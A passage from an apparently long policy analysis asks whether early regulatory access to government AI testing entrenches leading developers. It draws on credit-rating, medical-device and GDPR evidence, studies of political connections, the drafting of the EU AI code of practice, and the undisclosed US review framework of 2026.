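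New rules can also burden newcomers more than established firms. The SEC bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its annual revenue, and in March 2026 it refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency with an unusually large order from one client, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported. The rule sensibly keeps agencies from depending on companies they judge, but S&P had revenue of $3.3 billion in 2023, so a client would have to pay it $330 million to reach the limit. British rules instead favor small agencies. A borrower that plans to use two or more agencies should consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, as the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* explains.

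The evidence can't settle how much each explanation contributed, because there is no comparable American market without SEC recognition and the leaders were already ahead when the privilege began. The history does show that ending a privilege after three decades is a poor way to learn its effects, and a weak remedy if those effects were large. The leaders' share fell by less than five percentage points in 16 years, and even that came too late for a company that wanted to compete in 1980.

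### Data protection: concentration with no access at all

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful contrast because it applied the same rules to everyone who handled Europeans' personal data, with no privileged place for any company. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

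In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the relative concentration of the market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded across the whole market by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

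A website that is liable for its suppliers' mistakes has good reason to keep the suppliers that look most able to comply. That is enough to help the largest companies, even if they have never met a regulator. A rise in AI concentration after a new safety law therefore does not by itself show that early access was the cause. The effect also faded, so a jump in the leaders' share during the first weeks of a new rule may not last.

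### Which conditions hold for AI testing

These cases differ in what the regulator knew, what it published and what else depended on its decision. AI testing shares several of the conditions that shaped them, though some only in part.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Who gained | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants can't see the criteria | Credit ratings before the reform | Incumbents | Largely holds |
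| Compliance has a high fixed cost | Class III devices, website suppliers | Incumbents | Holds for developers that take part |
| Other rules require recognition | Credit ratings | Incumbents | Not yet, apart from possible effects on government purchasing |
| Officials know some companies better | Drugs | Companies with many past products | Plausible |
| The first product satisfies most of the demand | Drugs | The first entrant | Probably weak |
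| The regulator publishes what it learned from the first product | Devices | Followers | Mostly missing |
| Review gets lighter as risks become familiar | Devices | Newcomers most of all | Possible, depending on the threshold |

AI model review most clearly resembles credit rating regulation in its secrecy, because the benchmarks are classified and the US review framework is unpublished. But a developer knows that a review exists and can ask whether its model qualifies, while the SEC offered rating agencies less than this in 1980.

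Familiarity probably helps the five companies that had standing agreements in May, since testers have examined more of their models. But Carpenter's model fits this review less well than it first seems to, because his regulator can take as long as it likes and answers for the harm caused by drugs it approves. Executive Order 14409 caps the review at 30 days, and the review doesn't end in government approval. The cap limits how much time familiarity can save. A month is also far less than the 7.2 months that separated Stern's pioneers from their followers, although frontier models go out of date much sooner than heart valves.

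The first entrant's protection should also be weak, because developers release new models so often that officials can always expect a better one soon. Cybersecurity could be an exception. If the government wants defenders to have a powerful model before attackers do, the first such model is urgent and the second is much less so.

The device evidence is the best reason to think that the leaders might be doing work that benefits everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic went through American testing first and presumably spent time helping officials work out how to do it, so later developers get testers with more experience. But in Stern's study, later entrants gained most when they knew what to put in their applications, and developers can't learn that from a classified benchmark. Much of the knowledge gained from the leaders' early work therefore stays with them and the government.

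Rogers's results are relevant to the threshold for a covered frontier model. Capabilities that alarm officials this year may be ordinary in two years, and if the threshold stays where it is, it will cover many small developers whose models pose no new risk. Raising it as the risks become familiar would have roughly the same effect on AI developers as moving a device to a lower class had on its makers.

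The recognition condition is the most likely to change. No American law requires a bank or a hospital to buy only AI models that the government has tested. If procurement rules, insurers or financial supervisors began to require this, developers would need a testing agreement to sell their models, as rating agencies needed recognition after 1975. The SEC let other rules depend on its list of recognized agencies for three decades before the law set out how to get onto it. For AI, the criteria for getting a testing agreement could still be set before other rules depend on having one.

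## Studies of political access: what contact with officials is worth to a firm

The rating agencies had a formal place on a government list. Most contact between companies and officials is less formal, such as a meeting at the White House, a lobbyist who once worked for a senator, or an employee who sits on the town council. Economists who have measured the value of such contacts usually find that the connected firm gains.

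Rivals' losses matter as much to entrenchment as the gain to the firm with access, and three of the four studies below contain little evidence about rivals. The fourth, on Italian firms, covers newcomers, but its evidence about them is correlational.

### White House visits and share prices

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, used Obama White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 to find out when corporate executives met important policymakers. They then looked at how the companies' shares performed.

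This is an event study. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a jump when news arrives shows what investors think the news is worth. Much of a share's movement comes from the market as a whole, and the usual method subtracts that part:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from how the share moved with the market in earlier months. For example, if α is zero, β is 1.2, the market rises 1% and the share rises 2%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

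Brown and Huang found positive abnormal returns around the meetings. Afterwards the companies also received more government contracts and were more likely to get regulatory relief, which the researchers judged from the tone of regulatory news.

But White House meetings don't happen at random. Officials may invite companies that are already doing well, and executives may ask for a meeting when they have a promising deal to discuss. Brown and Huang therefore also studied the 2016 election, because Donald Trump's surprise victory suddenly made contacts in the Obama administration nearly worthless, at a time companies had not chosen. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, companies with access to the Obama White House trailed the overall market by about 0.8 percentage points in the three days after the vote, which is equivalent to $800 million for a company worth $100 billion.

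Using the election helps separate the effect of access from the timing of meetings, but it does less to address which companies got meetings. Companies with access to Obama's officials may have been the ones whose business suited his policies, in which case Trump's win would have hurt them even if their executives had never met those officials. Comparing companies within an industry reduces this problem, but two insurers can depend on the same health law to very different degrees.

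The contracts are the best clue to whether access hurts rivals, since a contract that one company wins is often one that another wanted, but the result doesn't show who would have won them otherwise. Regulatory relief is more ambiguous, because a looser rule may help a whole industry. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Brown and Huang call access a possible source of competitive advantage. They mention a *Wall Street Journal* article claiming that Google's frequent visits helped persuade the Federal Trade Commission to drop an antitrust investigation. If that is true, Google's competitors probably lost something, but it is one disputed episode.

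### When the official leaves

A new president changes far more than who gets meetings. Senators leave one or a few at a time, so their departures are a cleaner test of what access is worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked in a senator's office saw their revenue fall by 24% when that senator left. They lost a former boss in power, but their knowledge of legislation had not changed.

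In the working-paper version, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with the employment histories of congressional staff. They compared lobbyists whose former boss left office with lobbyists from the same party and chamber whose former boss stayed. The departures affected 88 lobbyists who had worked for a senator and 145 who had worked for a member of the House. About half of the departures were voluntary retirements.

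Revenue dropped in the first six months after the senator left, with no gradual decline beforehand, and was still about 20% lower three years later. For a lobbyist with the median revenue, the loss was $182,000 a year. The size of the drop depended heavily on the senator's power. It was 36% when the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, but there was no detectable loss when the senator sat on neither.

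So clients pay for a lobbyist's connections. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues note that they have no direct evidence of what clients get for their money. Clients presumably expect some benefit, although some may hire a well-connected lobbyist mainly because their competitors have one. The study has no data on those competitors.

It does suggest that this sort of contact is a weak barrier to entry in frontier AI, because developers can buy it from lobbyists. The average lobbying firm in the data had about three lobbyists and revenue of close to $700,000, so a developer that can pay to train a frontier model can afford to hire one. But a developer can't buy an established relationship with the government's testers from a lobbyist.

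Personal contacts also lose their value when officials leave office. An agreement with an agency can continue under new officials, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements did when Trump succeeded Biden, so it is a more plausible source of lasting advantage than a friendship with a senator or a president.

### Favour or information

The benign explanation for these findings is that officials learn something useful from the companies they talk to. Banking offers a way to test this, because banks that regulators rightly trusted should later fare differently from banks they merely favoured.

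Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied all American commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement actions against those that lobbied. In a hypothetical case where regulators acted against 10% of banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 5.5% of comparable banks that did.

The working-paper version of Lambert (2015) covers severe enforcement actions from 1999 to 2012, such as cease-and-desist orders, which courts can enforce. It adjusts for measures of the six things supervisors rate when they examine a bank. But banks choose whether to lobby, which could still bias the estimated effect of lobbying. Well-run banks might lobby more, which would exaggerate the effect, or troubled banks might, which would hide it.

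Lambert addressed this by using instrumental variables. A valid instrument changes how much a bank lobbies but has no other connection with enforcement. Lambert used the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington, since lobbying costs less for a bank nearby, and the number of offices the bank had at the start, a measure of its early size. Distance is a fairly convincing instrument. The number of offices is less so, because regulators may treat big banks differently for reasons unrelated to lobbying, though Lambert also ran the comparison without the large banks.

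Lambert found that banks that lobbied were riskier and performed worse than their peers. If lobbying mainly conveyed good information, they should have been healthier. The finding looks more consistent with Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the agency learns something unfavorable about a firm and keeps quiet.

In a research brief based on Lambert's paper, the Cato Institute accepts that it is hard to prove that information played no part. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2019) argue in *Lobbying, Regulatory Enforcement and Corporate Governance* that it did play a part. They found that bank holding companies were more likely to lobby if they had good corporate governance but a poorly performing set of subsidiaries. Such a company can tell its regulator something true that its accounts don't show, and the regulator may be right to listen.

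Close ties to a regulator do not always lead to leniency. The working version of Lambert's paper mentions a study by Shive and Forster, which found that a regulator became more likely to act against a financial company after the company hired someone from that regulator.

A bank that avoids an enforcement order saves money that its rivals may have to spend. But the lobbying banks underperformed, so the leniency did not clearly strengthen their market position. Lambert's comparison also can't show whether regulators were harsher towards the other banks than they would have been without any lobbying.

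The information argument is stronger for AI testing than for bank lobbying, because the purpose of a test is to collect information that only the developer has. Lambert's check could also be applied to AI testing. If officials are learning from early access, models they examine and don't object to should cause fewer serious problems after release than comparable models they never saw. More problems would suggest that familiarity had made the testers lenient. It would be harder to interpret a finding of fewer problems, because testers also help developers fix what they find.

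### Connected firms and newcomers in Italy

Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, come closest to testing entrenchment itself. They combined records on Italian firms, workers, patents and elections from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected in any year it employed a local politician. Italian councillors and mayors can hold ordinary jobs while in office, and local governments issue many of the permits and licences that firms need. In the working-paper version (Akcigit et al., 2018), 63% of connections arose because someone already on the firm's staff entered politics.

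On average, 4.5% of the firms in an industry were connected, but they provided a third of the jobs. Within a market, the largest firms employed the most politicians relative to their white-collar staff and, among firms that patented, filed the fewest patents. The researchers call this a "leadership paradox". Firms that employed a high-ranking politician, such as a mayor, were about 24% less likely to close in any given year than unconnected firms of similar size.

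Stronger firms may attract politicians, so Akcigit and colleagues studied close local elections. They compared firms employing a member of the party that narrowly won with firms employing a member of the party that narrowly lost. Since chance largely decides a near tie, the two groups should be alike on average before the vote, and they had been growing at similar rates. In the following year, employment grew about 4 percentage points more at firms on the winning side, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.4 to 7.4 points. Productivity did not grow detectably faster at those firms.

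That is good evidence that connections can make a firm bigger without making it better, which is half of what entrenchment means. The other half is harder to see in these results, because they compare connected firms with each other and leave out competitors that employ no politician. Firms linked to narrow losers also did worse than firms whose party lost by a wide margin, perhaps because they had counted on a permit or contract that never came, or had spent heavily on the campaign. Some of the 4-point gap therefore comes from the harm of backing the losing side.

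Akcigit and colleagues also compared the entry of new firms across markets. Where the share of connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the yearly entry rate was about 0.3 points lower, against typical rates of roughly 5 to 9%. The share of the market made up of firms less than five years old was 2.9 points smaller. New firms in these markets were more likely to have a politician on staff from the start, as if a connection had become part of what it took to enter.

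Akcigit and colleagues say these relationships aren't necessarily causal. Bureaucracy is the obvious alternative explanation. The industries with the most bureaucracy also had the most political connections, and bureaucracy keeps newcomers out without any help from politicians, as Rogers found with medical devices. The study adjusted for lasting differences between industries and between regions, but rules that tightened in one market over time could still have produced both patterns.

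Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power* also reports estimates of the overall cost from an economic model. Connections raise Italian output by 1.2% by helping firms through red tape, but they lower the present value of output by 3% because protected leaders face less competition. These estimates are rough, and the model assumes that a connected incumbent escapes burdens that an entrant must bear. The red tape itself costs an estimated 4% of output, so making the rules lighter for everyone could raise output more than helping a few firms get around them.

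The leading Italian firms patented little for their size, whereas the leading AI developers keep releasing better models. If the AI developers hold their position, better products will be at least part of the reason, so the effect of access will be harder to isolate than it was in Italy.

### What an event study of AI would need

Some of the main events in access to AI regulators have clear dates, including the testing agreements of May 2026 and the accord of that September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord's text on the day he hosted the companies, which makes its date especially clear. Several of the companies are also publicly traded, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet.

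A rise in the signatories' shares would not mean much alone. The combination with their rivals' shares is more informative:

| Signatories' shares | Rivals' shares | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | Investors expect signatories to take business from the others |
| Rise | Rise | Investors expect milder rules for the whole industry |
| Fall | Rise | Investors expect oversight to burden the signatories |
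| Fall | Fall | Investors expect stricter rules for everyone |

Only the first combination would support the entrenchment claim. Even then, investors might be expecting safer products from the signatories.

The small number of companies is a serious obstacle. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a company's shares typically move 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over three days these movements add up to about 1.5 × √3, or 2.6%. For an effect of 0.8 points, the size of the one in 2016, to stand out from the noise at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need about

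(1.96 × 2.6 / 0.8)² ≈ 41 companies

and their shares would have to move independently. The accord had six signatories, all of them technology companies exposed to much the same news. Only a far larger effect would be visible.

Other news came out at the same time. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation, which any developer would welcome, whether or not it had joined the accord. The companies and Trump also backed expanding data centres that day, which could raise Nvidia's share price regardless of what the accord said about safety.

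Comparison companies are also hard to choose. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, but a benefit to the signatories would raise the value of Amazon's large investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. The developers that entrenchment would hurt most are small and mostly private, or don't exist yet.

Access may not have begun on the date of signing. The White House had still not published its testing framework in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a researcher couldn't say exactly what the participants had received, or when. Brown and Huang relied on White House visitor logs, which Trump closed to the public in April 2017. A study of meetings in his second term would need those logs or some other complete record.

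A study of private companies can't use share price as its outcome measure. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in either May or September 2026. Valuations from funding rounds are a poor substitute, because rounds are infrequent and investors agree on the price some time before the announcement.

Federal contracts would be a better measure. The government publishes most awards with a date and an amount, whether or not the supplier is publicly traded, and Brown and Huang found an effect on contracts. A researcher could compare the change in awards to developers with early access against the change for similar developers without it. If both groups' awards rise, the government may just be buying more AI, but if one group's awards rise while the other's fall and the total stays level, business has moved from one to the other. Sales to private customers would matter more for entrenchment,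 but companies rarely publish them in enough detail.

Researchers may learn more about the value of access from officials' departures than from signing ceremonies. When an official with close ties to one developer leaves, that developer's contacts get worse while the tests and everyone's models stay the same. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used senators' departures for the same reason. The former Anthropic employee who lost the job of running CAISI in 2026 is an example, but four days in the job was too short for much to have changed. The departure of an official who had dealt with the same companies for years would give researchers more to measure.

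## Interviews and records: who shapes the rules for frontier AI

The evidence on how AI companies influence policy is more direct than evidence from share prices or election results, but less rigorous. It comes from researchers who interviewed policy experts, campaigners who obtained lobbying papers, and reporters who spoke to people who had attended private meetings. These sources can show who attended meetings, and sometimes whose wording ended up in the text of the rules.

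For early access to entrench the leading developers through the rules, they must have better access than other developers, that access must change the rules, and the new rules must leave rivals worse off than the ones officials would otherwise have written. There is good evidence of unequal access in both Brussels and Washington, and reasonable evidence that it changed some texts, but evidence of harm to rival developers is thin.

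### What policy experts told researchers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at American, European and British think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. Their definition of capture excludes lobbying that leads to a good rule.

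The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists hold private meetings, briefings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power steer research | 10 |
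| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content and personal ties affect news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel of influence closest to early access. One think-tank executive said that companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments of 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer described a motive close to raising rivals' costs, saying that a large company may want the government to turn the company's existing practice into law, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

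Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. The think-tank executive thought that developers hadn't succeeded commercially and so weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers. An economist said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" in an industry where one training run can cost a billion dollars.

The first of these reasons is much weaker now, since Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers by late 2025. The second is still a good argument about companies that can't afford to train a frontier model, but it doesn't cover a developer that can afford the training and then has to guess what the government's testers want.

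Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules, or none. This fear differs from David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, because weak rules usually help newcomers too. Two experts independently mentioned a challenger that used its contacts, the French start-up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

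Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their work. They found interviewees through searches, lists of experts and referrals, so the sample isn't representative. It includes nobody who worked for a developer at the time, although those people know best what companies ask for in private. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important after seeing it on a list, not how much it changed policy. The interviews ended six months before the first American testing agreements, so none of the experts could judge how those agreements would work.

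### Later studies of influence

Two studies from 2026 use written records instead. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, conclude that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched news articles about major international AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, in which AI companies used techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a good source for tactics that companies use in public, but not for judging whether a tactic worked or which AI companies gained at the expense of others.

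The other study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, which scholars call information capture. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

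The result is reassuring only about public comments, which anyone can submit. A company that already meets officials regularly has less need to put its best arguments in a public file. Being cited also doesn't mean that a commenter changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them. But other research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

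### The EU code and its separate workshops

The best-documented case of unequal access is the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code explains how companies that provide these models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reconstructed the drafting from confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Both groups campaign against corporate influence and interpret almost everything in that light, but much of what they report is specific enough to check.

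Model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the people chairing the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitations. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the organisers never sent them the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, the other participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked, but they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

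Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a small group of leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If true, this is closer to early access than the workshops were, because it gave a few leading companies something other developers did not get.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, responding to the investigation, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part "through the same channels".

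That answer is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open only to model providers. The Commission could have defended them better by arguing that providers have to carry out what the code asks and know what is technically possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the process a possible compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the drafting as inclusive but thought its speed and technical detail made it hard to follow.

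The text became weaker between the second draft and the third, as Corporate Europe Observatory describes:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Companies carry out copyright checks | Companies make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
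| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words. In their lobbying papers, they had also objected to the copyright measures. This is fairly strong evidence of influence, though it doesn't prove that the workshops were responsible, since both companies also sent their papers to EU member states. The Commission also wanted lighter regulation, and the American vice president had warned in February 2025 that EU rules could kill the technology. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter, whose work on drug approvals makes him a good judge of such cases. He argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences doesn't by itself prove capture.

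The companies could also refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not join without significant changes, and a civil society representative told the investigators that a code without the big companies would be "a joke". Because the code is voluntary, the threat of refusing gives the companies whose signatures matter most far more leverage than a small developer would have.

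But none of the three changes in the table obviously hurts a rival AI developer. They hurt authors, publishers and people whom a model might discriminate against. Members of the European Parliament objected that the drafts were narrowing a law they had already agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). That is a serious complaint about democracy but not about competition. The lighter duties apply to every provider that signs, and copyright checks on purchased datasets would probably have burdened a developer with few lawyers more than Google.

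Challengers including Mistral, the Finnish company Silo AI and the open-source platform Hugging Face attended the provider workshops alongside the American giants. The main division was between companies that build models and everyone else. Among smaller businesses, those that build products on other companies' models probably have the best grounds for complaint. Civil society groups protested that the third draft left these downstream businesses to assess some of the risks alone, which the largest companies had long wanted. This moves work from the leaders to their customers, and it could hurt a start-up badly without protecting the leaders from a competing model.

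The campaigners also questioned the consultants who helped the Commission organise the drafting. All three firms had ties to model providers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several providers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the EU's ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, but could compromise the consultants' advice. Insiders said the consultants managed meetings and summarised written comments. Summaries can matter when a thousand participants are commenting, but no one has shown that these summaries favoured the consultants' clients.

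### A framework that only some companies have seen

The campaigners in Brussels could compare drafts, but in Washington nobody outside a small circle has seen any version of the review framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The government was already negotiating release standards with AI companies by early July 2026, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The White House met its 1 August deadline. It then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

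On 4 August the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with more than ten companies. They included Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Some of the companies were still discussing whether another meeting was needed, so they may have been able to influence a text that officials had already called finished. Gold (2026) found in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller companies and open-source developers were generally left out of these conversations.

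Officials also told the companies that they would not review open-weight models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next morning. The exemption complicates the claim that secrecy hurts open-source developers, because they don't need to understand a review that doesn't apply to them. They can also release a model while OpenAI or Anthropic is still waiting. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on open models and were at the meeting, so they may have helped win the exemption. If so, their influence benefited every small open-weight developer.

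The secrecy probably matters most to a smaller company with a closed model approaching the threshold, because its larger competitors have already heard officials explain the process. Open-weight developers could end up in the same position if the exemption proves temporary.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They wrote that sharing it only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" the use of those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have good reasons, including national security, to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and procedures.

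The coalition is broad enough that the letter is unlikely to be a front for one company's rivals, but that doesn't make its prediction about competition more accurate. The groups said only that the predicted effect "may" occur, and they gave no example of a developer that had lost customers or delayed a model. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests testing the prediction by checking whether officials also brief open-source developers.

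### The lawsuit and the government's reasons

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued on 1 September, after requesting the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. Its main complaint, as Joe Allen (2026) put it in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's website, is that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

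Two people who gave sworn statements supporting the case run businesses that depend on AI. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) describes himself as a founding partner of a company that builds and invests in AI start-ups. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026) describes himself as the head of a company that makes litigation software for lawyers. Businesses like theirs seem more like customers of the leading AI developers than rivals. An unpredictable release schedule can harm customers, but that harm is not entrenchment.

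The lawsuit has so far produced a list of records but none of the records themselves. In September the two sides agreed on which records the government would look for. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework itself is seven pages long, and another record is a draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite the September agreement. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

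The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government is withholding them partly because it drew the names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. So officials were already deciding who could use new models more than a month before they finished the framework, and they were choosing from the developers' own customers. This might let a participating developer reward its best clients, but it is doubtful that the arrangement gives participants an advantage, because a developer outside the scheme can sell to anyone without asking.

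The government's main argument is national security. It says disclosure could cause "grave damage", and it also cites companies' commercial secrets, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. National security is a weak reason for hiding the procedure because, as The Next Web points out, an attacker would learn very little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. The government maintains that it cannot separate out any part of the seven pages for release, although it has already gone through the framework with more than ten companies.

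Officials also have good reasons to consult developers. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as unavoidable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. In a survey that Tran and colleagues describe, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An agency that designed tests for AI models without consulting anyone who builds them would probably design bad tests. This justifies talking first to the companies with the most advanced models, but not leaving smaller developers uninformed once the work is finished, when telling them would take almost no effort.

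### How Zuckerberg came to draft the accord

The September accord is the clearest case of a company executive writing the text. Stan, drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the White House lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

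These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But the two news organisations agree on the main point, and Politico cited five people who knew about the meeting. Within about a week of a conversation over dinner, the president signed the resulting document, a single page with no penalties or timetable. Neither account suggests that a smaller developer saw the draft.

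This is very strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't show harm to competitors, because the accord asks nothing of a company that didn't sign it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were both at the lunch, and neither of their companies signed, so a lack of access wasn't what kept them out. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". That fits an attempt to head off legislation better than an attempt to protect a privilege.

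The more plausible danger is that Congress later uses the page as a template for a law. The European experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made a similar point. One thought the stage before legislators draft a law may matter most because it sets the framing, and that the most powerful companies may be more involved then than anyone else.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

A standing agreement with an agency should last longer than a friendship with an official, but it is less useful if the agency is unstable. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also quotes two former officials who said that the White House had recently become the centre's informal supervisor, although CAISSI is still formally an independent division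 of the Commerce Department.

CAISSI's director lasted four days in the spring, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now does both jobs. CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. Wei and colleagues had recommended more technical expertise in government to reduce the government's dependence on industry. A centre this small that is losing staff is likely to rely on the companies it tests.

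Critics of the centre's closer ties to the White House told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise decisions or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Capture, as Laffont and Tirole model it, could explain why an agency keeps its findings to itself, but so could a staff shortage or an administration that wants to control the news. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which fits the capture theory badly. A company that benefited from a weak tester would have little reason to ask for that, unless it hoped a strong federal centre would keep individual states from testing models themselves.

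The missing reports could plausibly put rivals at a disadvantage, whatever the reason they are missing. When the centre published its evaluations, any developer could learn something about how officials test a model. Developers with testing agreements can still talk to the testers directly, but everyone else now has to work from old reports. This makes an agreement more valuable even though the centre has become weaker.

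### What companies did with their pledges

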